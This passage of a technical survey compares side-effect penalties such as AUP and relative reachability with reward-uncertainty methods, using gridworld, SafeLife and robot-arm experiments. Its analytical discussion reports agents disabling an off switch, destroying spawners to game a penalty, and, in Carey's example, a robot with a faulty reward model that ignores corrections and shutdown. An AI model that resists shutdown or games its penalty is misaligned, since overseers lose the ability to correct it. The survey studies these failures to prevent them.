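In the far-away vase environment, the vase is on the robot's path but was nowhere near Alice's. She would have behaved the same way whether or not she cared about the vase, so the robot infers a weight close to zero for it and breaks it. With either penalty, the robot leaves the vase intact.

The inferring robot passes five of the six tests, but three of the worlds don't measure whether a robot avoids side effects. The apples and hard batteries worlds require a robot to do something nobody asked for, which a side-effect penalty can't make it do. The easy batteries world tests whether a robot will make a change that people want. In the other three worlds, relative reachability passes every test and inference fails one. Inference is therefore better at recognizing changes that people want, while a penalty is better at protecting things when there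 is no evidence that people value them.

The failure with the far-away vase also depends on how the robot uses what it has inferred. Shah and colleagues keep a single best estimate of the reward weights. Because the prior is centred on zero, a feature without evidence gets a weight of about zero, so the robot acts as if it were sure the vase didn't matter. A robot that kept the whole posterior and planned for the worst case would still consider large negative weights and could take the detour. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the posterior, but they used only the average of the samples, and the method was slower and noisier. They suggest risk-averse planning as future work. Their table therefore compares penalties with a way of learning the reward, but doesn't test caution about what remains unknown.

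In another experiment, the robot doesn't know where Alice started and treats every starting state as equally likely. It still passes the tests it passed before. It also avoids breaking the far-away vase, because Alice might have started somewhere from which her shortest route would have broken it. The robot loses its false liking for carpets too, which arose because knowing the exact starting state made it rely too much on a few possible routes.

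The assumed number of steps $T$ matters more. If the robot thinks Alice has taken only one or two actions, almost any reward could explain them, and it learns little. If it thinks she has been there much longer than she has, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that she cares about it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks. Someone who collected two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them very much, and no reward explains well why someone would leave the train without a battery until the 98th step. In these tests, a wrong $T$ moved the robot's performance towards that of a robot with only the written reward, but no lower.

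In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere with events in a changing world, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. The toy train is evidence against a simple version of this objection, since the robot leaves the train running even though its position changes. But the train returns to where it was, unlike a dish of sushi that somebody has eaten, and Shah and colleagues didn't test a world where the robot should let something disappear for good.

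They point out several problems with their own method. The robot has to know how its world works, and somebody has to choose the features by hand. It can't learn from conditions that people enjoy but didn't create, such as oxygen in the air. It may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it. The inferred reward also favours leaving everything as it is, which inherently conflicts with the reward Alice wrote to get something changed. They tried using Alice's reward as the centre of the prior instead of adding it to the inferred reward afterwards, and found little difference.

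### Choosing the weight without the hidden score

A penalty that works at one weight may do nothing at another, and researchers have often chosen the weight using information that a designer wouldn't have. In their 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden performance score to choose weights between 0.1 and 300. This is a reasonable way to compare incentives, because no method does worse just because its weight was badly chosen. But a designer who could calculate the hidden score could use it as the agent's reward and wouldn't need a penalty.

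Different tuning of the penalty strength may also explain a disagreement between two of the studies. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues used the same kind of world, but their AUP agent with that baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty strength $\lambda$ was above 1, and their default was 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues add that their findings about the switch don't carry over to the version by Leike and colleagues, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

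The 2019 AUP study is more encouraging in one respect, because a single weight of 0.67 worked in all five worlds. But those worlds are alike in that each task is worth 1 and the agent's auxiliary values are on a similar scale. Tong and colleagues tried several weights between 1 and 20 and found similar behaviour in most of their worlds, except that at a weight of 1 the agent could go back to smashing empty vats.

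Uncertainty-based methods also have settings to tune. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning rule and reference point after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland. Shah and colleagues tuned each method's trade-off with the written reward in worlds where they knew the true reward. A designer could not use either approach to choose these settings for a hazard nobody has thought of.

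The best rule so far is the one for future tasks, which sets the penalty weight as high as possible while the agent still completes its visible task. For the neural networks, Krakovna and colleagues relaxed this to at least 90% of the full task reward. The rule should work in the easy battery world, where too high a weight would stop the robot from using the battery. The visible reward would then fall, and the designer would know to lower the weight. In the hard version, the robot can collect its whole visible reward at the door while the train runs down, so the designer would have no sign that the penalty is too strong.

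Overman and Bayati prove limits on how often violations occur in their system, which adjusts the weight as it runs. The difficulty then lies in choosing the score that defines a violation, because no adjustment to the weight will protect the vase if the score leaves it out.

### What a small world can establish

Gridworld experiments are most convincing when they show a method failing. In the 2020 study, every exact agent learned the best policy for its reward, which the researchers confirmed with a separate calculation. When such an agent takes the sushi, poor learning can't be the cause. A more capable agent with the same reward and options would take it too, so the failure is best treated as a defect in the reward.

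Success in a gridworld is weaker evidence than failure, partly because researchers tend to introduce a method along with worlds that suit it. Krakovna and colleagues introduced the sushi world, where a better baseline helps. Turner and colleagues introduced the off-switch test, which relative reachability fails and AUP passes. Tong and colleagues designed the vat world so that an agent needs both of their extra terms to succeed. Shah and colleagues are an exception, because they included a world designed to expose their own method's weakness.

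The scores also don't measure how often an agent would do damage in other environments. An average of one side effect per episode in the vase world means only that one vase stands on the shortest path. Several of the agents have a perfect model of what happens if they do nothing, and almost every world is deterministic, so the tests avoid the difficulty of calculating baselines when chance events occur.

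These experiments do not show which remedy is safer. Lavaland has no side-effect penalty, and the penalty studies include no robot that plans for the worst plausible reward. A fair test would compare both remedies in one world that has unfamiliar ground that may be good or bad, objects the robot can permanently damage, and changes that people want. The designers would also have to set every weight, prior and reference point before seeing the true reward.

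## SafeLife experiments

SafeLife generates its levels at random, so they aren't designed to suit a particular method, and no agent can solve them exactly. SafeLife is therefore the hardest test so far of side-effect penalties, though not of reward uncertainty.

### The game and its score

In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Under these rules, some patterns stay still, some oscillate and some grow chaotically. *SafeLife 1.0* adds an agent that can move around the grid and create or destroy the cells next to it. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Once it has completed enough of its task (half, in the benchmark levels), it can leave through an exit for 1 more point.

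Green patterns lie around and between the goals. The reward ignores them, and they break easily. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give an example in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, where the agent puts a single cell next to a stable green structure and the structure is gone a few steps later. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A yellow pattern soon grows back if the agent disturbs it, but a green one usually doesn't.

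To measure side effects, the program lets the level run for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and records how often each position $x$ holds a green cell. It does the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. If $\rho_A(x)$ and $\rho_0(x)$ are the two sets of frequencies, the side-effect score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\rho_A, \rho_0)}{\sum_x \rho_0(x)}$$

EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by $k$ squares counts as $\tanh(k/5)$, about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. An agent that destroys four of seven green cells scores 4/7, or 0.57, and one that leaves them all alone scores 0.

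The copy without the agent is an inaction baseline that runs from the start, so the test contains one of the contested design choices. The score doesn't penalize the agent for a green pattern that would have died anyway, but it gets worse if the agent saves that pattern. Burden and colleagues note that the score can rise above 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply. SafeLife therefore can't show whether a method allows useful changes outside the task, which is where penalties failed in the battery world of Shah and colleagues.

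Researchers may use this score only for testing. According to the benchmark's home page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, any penalty used in training must apply to every type of cell. A penalty for disturbing only green cells would be like a penalty for breaking vases, because in both cases the designer already knows which side effect to prevent.

### Penalizing every change

The first SafeLife agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural network's policy in small steps. Some also received a penalty of $\lambda$ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives some of the averages that *SafeLife 1.0* reports over ten attempts at each of 100 levels.

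| Task | $\lambda$ | Share of task done | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | – |
| Build, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
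| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Without spawners, a weight of 1 cuts the damage by 30% to 40% and only slightly reduces how much of its task the agent completes. A weight of 1.5 cuts the damage further, but the agent completes much less of its task.

The last row shows interference by an agent that learned its behaviour. Every new yellow cell is a departure from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by suppressing the yellow patterns or destroying the spawners. The disruption of yellow cells rises from 0.09 to 0.91, and the average episode grows from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues had predicted this kind of incentive from the starting-state baseline with their example of sushi on a conveyor belt, and here it appears in levels that were not designed to provoke it.

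The penalty did worst in navigation levels, where the agent only has to reach the exit through a mixture of fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

Partnership on AI, the non-profit organization that built SafeLife, later combined the results into one number:

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

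Reward is the share of the available reward, and length is the number of steps. An agent that does nothing scores 0. With the 2019 averages, the formula gives the agent that builds in levels with spawners about −15 without a penalty and −24 with a penalty weight of 1, so doing nothing would beat both. The factor of 200 is a judgment about how much the green cells matter, and a smaller factor would change this result.

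People who have practised the game score in the low to mid 90s, according to Partnership on AI. In October 2020, its *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* reported that AI agents were far less safe than people on these levels. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* warned that many agents would finish with negative scores. Those agents were small networks trained from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

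More training didn't solve the problem either. Burden and colleagues trained agents on building levels without a penalty for 5 to 30 million steps. They compared PPO with deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns the value of each action.

| Agent | Share of reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 0.66 | 0.32 |
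| PPO, 30 million steps | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Trained agents are much safer than agents that act at random, but beyond that, reward and side effects are only weakly related. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned a moderate reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that in those episodes the agent only partly knew what to do, and they suggest using its confidence to decide when it should be more conservative. This would make the agent cautious when it is unsure how to do the task, but it could still damage a green pattern if it were confident of a route through it.

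### AUP with one auxiliary reward

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested the version of AUP whose single auxiliary reward comes from an autoencoder. This version uses a stepwise baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for yellow cells that would have appeared anyway. The agent also doesn't need a simulator to predict what would happen without it.

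The penalty's weight rises gradually during training because an agent penalized heavily from the start would learn to do nothing before it learned the task.

AUP should also be more lenient than the simple penalty towards changes the agent can undo. Suppose the auxiliary reward is always between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way. The paper proves that the attainable values of the two states then differ by at most

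$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, as in these experiments, the limit on the penalty is 1 for one step, about 4.7 for five steps, and about 33 for a permanent change. An agent therefore receives only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside if it can soon push it back. The simple penalty applies in full for as long as the crate is out of place.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli compared the AUP agent with plain PPO and with the simple penalty on four tasks. They chose their settings on the first task alone and kept them for the other three.

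| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove, easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

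The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because nothing there moves by itself. The starting state would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing, so penalizing every change from it comes close to penalizing the hidden score. Random spawners change the state even when the agent does nothing, so the penalty no longer closely matches the hidden score. With them, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

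AUP did much better there. Its episodes were 67% as long as PPO's, which accounts for some of the improvement, since Burden and colleagues found that longer episodes tend to have more side effects. But shorter episodes can't account for all of it, because AUP also did less damage in the levels with more green cells, where its episodes were longer than PPO's (about 780 steps compared with 472).

One variant replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the values in a coarse picture of the level. In the levels with spawners, this variant matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. In the easy removal levels, it was no better than PPO. Even a nearly meaningless auxiliary reward can sometimes protect the green cells, but the learned one is more dependable.

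These results show that AUP can work in a large world without anyone specifying what to protect, which many people had doubted. They don't establish how well it compares with other penalties. One peer reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* called it a "proof of concept" and asked for a comparison with reachability, which the published experiments don't include. Another pointed out that several of the main results overlap considerably.

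### Results that nobody has explained

AUP needed about five auxiliary rewards in the small gridworld with the box. SafeLife is vastly larger, yet one was enough there, and agents with four or eight did worse. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that attainable values under different rewards are correlated in SafeLife, as they seem to be in the gridworlds. This would explain why one auxiliary reward is enough, but not why agents with more did worse.

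The way the extra rewards were made may partly explain this. When the autoencoder produces only one number, every further auxiliary reward is that same number or a multiple of it, so it contains no new information about the level. Each one still needs its own Q-network, which adds its own errors. An autoencoder that produces more numbers would allow rewards that differ in more than scale, but those were harder for the networks to learn, and side effects usually increased.

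The penalty weight has a narrow useful range. A final weight of 0.1 worked, and 0.5 made the agent more conservative. At higher weights the agent stopped moving, which a designer would at least notice.

AUP agents also learned faster than plain PPO once the penalty began. The penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to help the agent learn the task. If so, some of the drop in side effects could come from better training rather than from preserving options.

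The main comparison tested the agents on the same sets of eight levels they had trained on, so they may have learned those levels rather than learned to be careful. A further experiment partly addresses this by varying the number of training levels. Side effects tended to increase with more levels. But even when every episode took place on a new level, the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO, and a version with a 16-number code reduced them without losing reward.

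That experiment also shows how unstable the percentages are. With the default settings on easy building levels, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 27.8% of PPO's in the main comparison. In a blog post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner reports a lot of variance between sets of levels. He also couldn't explain why AUP did far better with spawners than in the seemingly easier removal levels. It is fairly safe to conclude that AUP does less damage than PPO, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

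The method also has a practical drawback, because the agent first has to act at random to train the autoencoder. Random action was by far the most destructive behaviour that Burden and colleagues measured. This is harmless in a simulator, but a household robot trained this way would do a lot of damage before it learned caution.

### Learning from a separate safe agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, changed how the penalty reaches the agent. They train a second agent whose only reward comes from the side-effect signal that SafeLife can supply at each step. The task agent then minimizes

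$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its usual training loss and $D$ measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the safe agent. The task agent never sees the side-effect signal itself. It pays for acting differently from an agent that has learned to avoid side effects and cares about nothing else.

On three of the four tasks, SARL's results were similar to those from subtracting the penalty directly from the reward. On the fourth, removing cells in levels with changing patterns, the agent with the direct penalty caused few side effects because it did very little, while the SARL agents learned the task. A safe agent trained only on building in still levels could also be reused to guide an agent that removed cells in changing levels, and it worked about as well as one trained alongside that agent.

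Miret and colleagues scored their agents on 100 levels that weren't used for training, which is stricter than the AUP comparison. However, they kept the version of each agent that finished those same levels fastest, so the test wasn't fully independent. They also say that the results depend strongly on $\beta$ and the penalty weight, and that they chose the settings by judgment. The safe agent can only pass on what its signal contains, so SARL still needs a good measure of side effects.

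### The missing test of reward uncertainty

No published SafeLife experiment appears to test an agent that plans cautiously over a reward posterior. The results above are therefore evidence that a penalty can scale up, but they do not show whether it works better than reward uncertainty would.

One reason for the gap is that worst-case planning needs a set of plausible rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* mentions this approach but doesn't pursue it, because the paper doesn't assume that a designer can specify the set. SafeLife is also far too large for the exact methods Turner and colleagues used to test AUP against many possible true rewards, so they ran those tests only in gridworlds. Since then, Bajgar and colleagues have learned a posterior from Atari images, so a SafeLife test may now be feasible.

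Testing inverse reward design in SafeLife would require different training levels. The usual levels are full of green cells, so if a designer tests a reward there that doesn't mention them, that is some evidence that the designer doesn't care about them. Inverse reward design would use this evidence, which would make the agent less careful. A fair test would leave green cells out of training, as Lavaland left out lava. This would also make the test harder for AUP, because its autoencoder would not have been trained on green cells.

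We can work out how the crudest worst-case planner would behave. Let $x_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is alive and 0 if it is dead, and let $x_i^0$ be its starting value. Suppose the agent knows the task reward but thinks that each living cell might add anything from $-W$ to $W$, independently of the others. If it measures reward from the starting state and plans for the worst case at each step, the unknown part contributes

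$$\min_{w}\, \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0) = -W \sum_i |x_i - x_i^0|$$

This is the simple penalty with $\lambda = W$. An agent with no idea which cells matter would therefore be careful in still levels and have the same reason to destroy the spawners in changing ones.

A better posterior could avoid this. If the agent had watched people walk through yellow patterns and around green ones, it could narrow the range of $w_i$ for yellow cells to almost nothing and keep it wide for green ones. The simple penalty has to treat all colours alike, and AUP distinguishes yellow cells from green ones only if they happen to affect its auxiliary reward differently. But if the people the agent watched had never gone near a green cell, it would still have to rely on its prior for those cells.

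## When the true reward was never among the possibilities considered

An agent can rely on its prior for green cells only if it considers rewards that depend on them. Suppose every reward the vase robot considers plausible ignores the vase. The robot may be unsure about muddy floors, but neither route affects them, so the short route scores 10 and the detour 8 under every reward. The robot therefore breaks the vase even if it plans for the worst case. An AUP robot could still take the detour. In the earlier example, breaking the vase lowers the attainable auxiliary value from 20 to 12, so the short route scores less than the detour at any penalty weight above 5.

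The results reverse if the short route wakes the robot's sleeping owner instead of breaking a vase. The owner would have woken up in the morning anyway, and the robot can still do nearly everything it could before. Its auxiliary values barely change, so AUP's penalty is close to zero and a robot using AUP takes the short route. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, as long as one of its plausible rewards subtracts 20 for noise.

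### What Bayesian updating does without the true reward

Bayes' theorem only moves probability between the hypotheses an agent started with. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows where the probability goes if none of them is true. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth would:

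$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose people walk around a vase on 70% of their trips through a room, crossing a carpet to do so. The robot has no feature for vases. It considers two hypotheses. One is that people like carpets, which predicts that they go around on 80% of trips, and the other is that they don't care where they walk, which predicts 50%. The divergence between the real probabilities $p$ and the predicted probabilities $q$ is 0.028 for the carpet hypothesis and 0.082 for indifference. After 100 trips, the odds in favour of the carpet hypothesis are about 224 to 1. If the carpet in the next room leads straight through a vase, the robot will follow it. Planning for the worst 10% of its posterior will hardly help, because the robot is almost certain that people like carpets.

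*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that the uncertainty ranges from a misspecified posterior can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the truth. The posterior's spread is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the agent should be.

More data can also make matters worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted a model that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the data grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, which they estimate from the data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds in favour of carpets would be only 1.7 to 1 after 100 trips. The robot would stay unsure for longer, but it still wouldn't consider vases.

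### Robots with missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In each round, the person orders one of ten actions, and the true reward depends on ten features of the action. The robot infers the weights of these features from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward, which may not be the one the person ordered.

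A robot whose reward model had the right features earned more reward than one that always obeyed, because it learned to correct the person's mistakes. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more often, but it still earned more than the always-obedient robot. A robot whose model lacked some of the right features disobeyed too often and could earn less than the always-obedient robot.

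In the vase example, suppose the robot's only feature is the written reward, which is 10 for the short route, 8 for the detour and 0 for staying put. A positive weight on this feature makes the short route best, and a negative weight makes staying put best. The detour is not the single best choice under any weight, so if the owner orders it, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues turned such orders into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the weights that best fit that order alone and checks whether they would recommend it. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always will. If they often don't, a feature is probably missing, and the robot obeys all later orders. In their simulations, this robot earned more reward than the original robot when features were missing and about the same when none were. The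 test relies on the best-fitting weights, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple one for a robot that uses its whole posterior.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried another test on a real robot arm. Most methods fix in advance how reliably people pursue what they want. Here, the robot infers this reliability, $\beta$, together with the weights $\theta$:

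$$P(\theta,\beta \mid \xi) \propto \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)\big)}{\int \exp\big(-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\bar\xi)\big)\,d\bar\xi}\;P(\theta,\beta)$$

The vector $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the person's demonstrated movement $\xi$. The movement's cost is $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where the weight vector $\theta$ always has length 1. If some $\theta$ explains the movement well, a high $\beta$ fits best. Otherwise, the movement looks random and only a low $\beta$ fits.

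Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights for these features. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

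The test failed when people started from a different position, where some movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. Those movements made the robot confident that people cared about the laptop, much as the robot in the earlier example became confident about carpets.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it while it moved. When they corrected something for which the robot had no feature, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. The robot that estimated its confidence did better because it mostly ignored corrections that its features couldn't explain. This keeps it from learning something false, but if it has no feature for the cup's angle, it still won't learn to hold the cup upright.

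Milli and colleagues' robot becomes more obedient when it can't explain an instruction, while Bobu and colleagues' robot becomes less responsive. If the instruction is to avoid a vase, obeying is clearly safer. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask, which seems better than ignoring the person when a mistake could do lasting damage.

Adding features makes the true reward less likely to be missing, but it also makes its absence harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that in a rich hypothesis space, some wrong hypothesis will usually fit any single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations. Their method also can't distinguish between a missing feature and a person who behaves differently from the model.

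### Wrong inferences from a list that includes the true reward

A robot can also be badly wrong when its hypothesis space does contain the true reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

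They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 gridworlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The robot then planned with its average reward. The table gives the regret for three kinds of error, with 24 trials each. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

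| Where the best route was | How the two sets differed | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Each had routes the other lacked | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only in the robot's assumed set | The robot's set contained all of the person's | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Only in the robot's assumed set | Each had routes the other lacked | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was 0 in every case, so most errors did no harm. The largest losses occurred when the person had only bad routes to choose from and the robot assumed there had been better ones. For example, a person who can only choose between two long routes through lava picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks that all the alternatives were shorter and had less lava, it infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person actually dislikes both.

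Freedman and colleagues found that when the options the robot assumed the person had included all of the person's actual options, and the best option was in both sets, the robot tended to be less confident than it should have been. On average, this error did slightly more good than harm. They therefore suggest assuming that people had many options. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, they say the robot should return to a safe baseline policy. Like a side-effect penalty, this response needs a safe default.

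Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how accurate the model of the person must be to guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and they describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world.

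For example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99 but the robot assumes 0.98. One possible reward function gives 980 for entering a hallway and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.98, the delayed penalty is worth 980 and cancels the reward for entering, so the robot can't rule this reward function out by watching the person. At 0.99, the penalty is worth 990, so each trip through the hallway loses 10, as much as the vase robot gets at the door.

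These theorems concern the worst case, not a typical one. A prior that favours small weights would make a penalty of 1,000 very unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, but then the designer has to make sure the true reward stays in the set.

A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless in their analysis because the robot observes the person's entire policy, so the error only rescales the inferred reward. With less evidence, the same error can matter a great deal. In the inverse reward design example, the robot weighed a single proxy against its prior, and overestimating $\beta$ removed its caution. Milli and colleagues likewise found that a wrong $\beta$ affects a robot that uses its posterior average but not one that uses the best-fitting weights.

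### A wrong reward model and the off switch

In the off-switch game, the robot lets people stop it because it can learn about the reward from their choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove this reason. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

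With the error, the risky action looks better to the robot whatever $\theta$ is, so teaching it about $\theta$ won't change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta = 1$, the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average can't be positive however the human gives orders. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose reward by shutting down.

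If the programmers instead make shutdown automatic, the human can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. This is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. If the reward equals what the robot expects to earn by continuing, its choice depends on whether avoiding the switch brings a tiny gain or loss.

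Carey also shows how a robot could pass a test like that of Milli and colleagues and still be dangerous. Suppose it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It then predicts the human's orders perfectly but carries out the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. These constructed cases show that the theorems about deference give no protection once the robot's model of the reward is wrong, though they don't show how often such errors occur.

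### How side-effect penalties fail

A side-effect penalty can protect value under a true reward that nobody listed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* points out that the bound that keeps AUP's penalty small for reversible changes also limits the loss of attainable true reward, as long as the agent can get back to the starting state and we rescale the true reward to lie between 0 and 1. The agent could return, earning nothing on the way at worst, and then do whatever is best under the true reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most it could earn is 100. It loses at most 9.6 of this if the way back takes 10 steps, and at most 63 if it takes 100.

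This guarantee concerns what an agent that knew the true reward could still achieve, so the preserved value is useful only if somebody corrects the agent. AUP also doesn't guarantee that the agent can return to the starting state. The penalty is small if the agent can easily go back, but it can also be small when the agent can't. Many tasks make an exact return impossible, since even the owner who goes back to sleep will remember being woken. If the robot's description of the state leaves out this memory, the robot will wrongly conclude that it has undone the harm.

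AUP has a similar problem when none of its auxiliary rewards depend on what the agent might damage. If they all depend only on the robot's position, the attainable value is 20 whether or not the vase breaks, so AUP doesn't penalize breaking it. The set doesn't have to include the true reward, but it needs at least one reward that is harder to obtain once the vase is broken. Rewards drawn at random over all states will usually include one, but a few that a designer chose for other reasons may not. The paper adds that an agent can have distant effects that don't change its auxiliary values.

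Errors in the robot's model of the world have a similar effect. Suppose the robot wrongly believes it could glue the vase back together, so it predicts an auxiliary value of 19 after breaking it instead of 12. The scaled penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.05, and the robot breaks the vase unless the penalty's weight is above 40. Worst-case planning also depends on the world model, because a robot that doesn't know the short route breaks the vase has no reason to avoid that route under any reward.

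A badly chosen weight can also make a penalty useless. In an extreme example from *RLVP* (2026), success at the task fell to zero in every run when a penalty for breaking rules was the only training signal. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight automatically, but this works only if the baseline action is safe. If doing nothing causes a crash, as it does for the driver on the winding road, no weight makes it a sensible baseline.

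### Comparing the failures

| Error | What the agent does | Warning | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plausible reward mentions the harm | Acts as if the harm didn't matter | Orders or demonstrations it can't explain, unless a known feature happens to fit them | Add the feature |
| Wrong model of the person | Usually little harm, sometimes the opposite of what people want | Often none | Change the model, since more data of the same kind may not help |
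| Sign error in the reward model | Pursues the wrong goal and ignores corrections | People notice, but the agent doesn't respond | Stop it by independent means |
| No auxiliary reward depends on the harm | Acts as if it had no penalty | None before the harm occurs | Add or randomize auxiliary rewards |
| Penalty weight too low | Acts much as if it had no penalty | None before the harm occurs | Raise the weight |
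| Penalty weight too high | Little or nothing | Immediate | Lower the weight |
| Unsuitable baseline | Interferes, undoes its work or ignores damage | Depends on the case | Choose another baseline |

A penalty that misses a harm usually leaves the agent no worse than the written reward alone would. The main exception is a penalty with a bad baseline, which can make an otherwise harmless agent do harm, such as taking someone's sushi. A wrong inference about the reward can be worse than none, because it can give the agent a new goal opposite to the right one.

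If the robot never considers the true reward, it may also have no reason to ask for help. When every reward it considers plausible favours the short route, it expects no answer that would change its choice, so it gains nothing by asking, even if asking has no downside. An AUP robot doesn't ask about the vase either, but it may keep the vase whole until the owner notices the omission.

AUP tends to miss harms that leave the agent's options intact, such as waking the owner or reading private letters. People can often correct the robot after one bad night, whereas they can't get a broken vase back. But some harms to people are severe without changing what a robot can do, and a posterior that includes them protects against them better than AUP does. This advantage depends on somebody thinking of the harm beforehand, and a designer who thought of noise could also give an AUP robot an auxiliary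 reward of 1 for every step the owner stays asleep.

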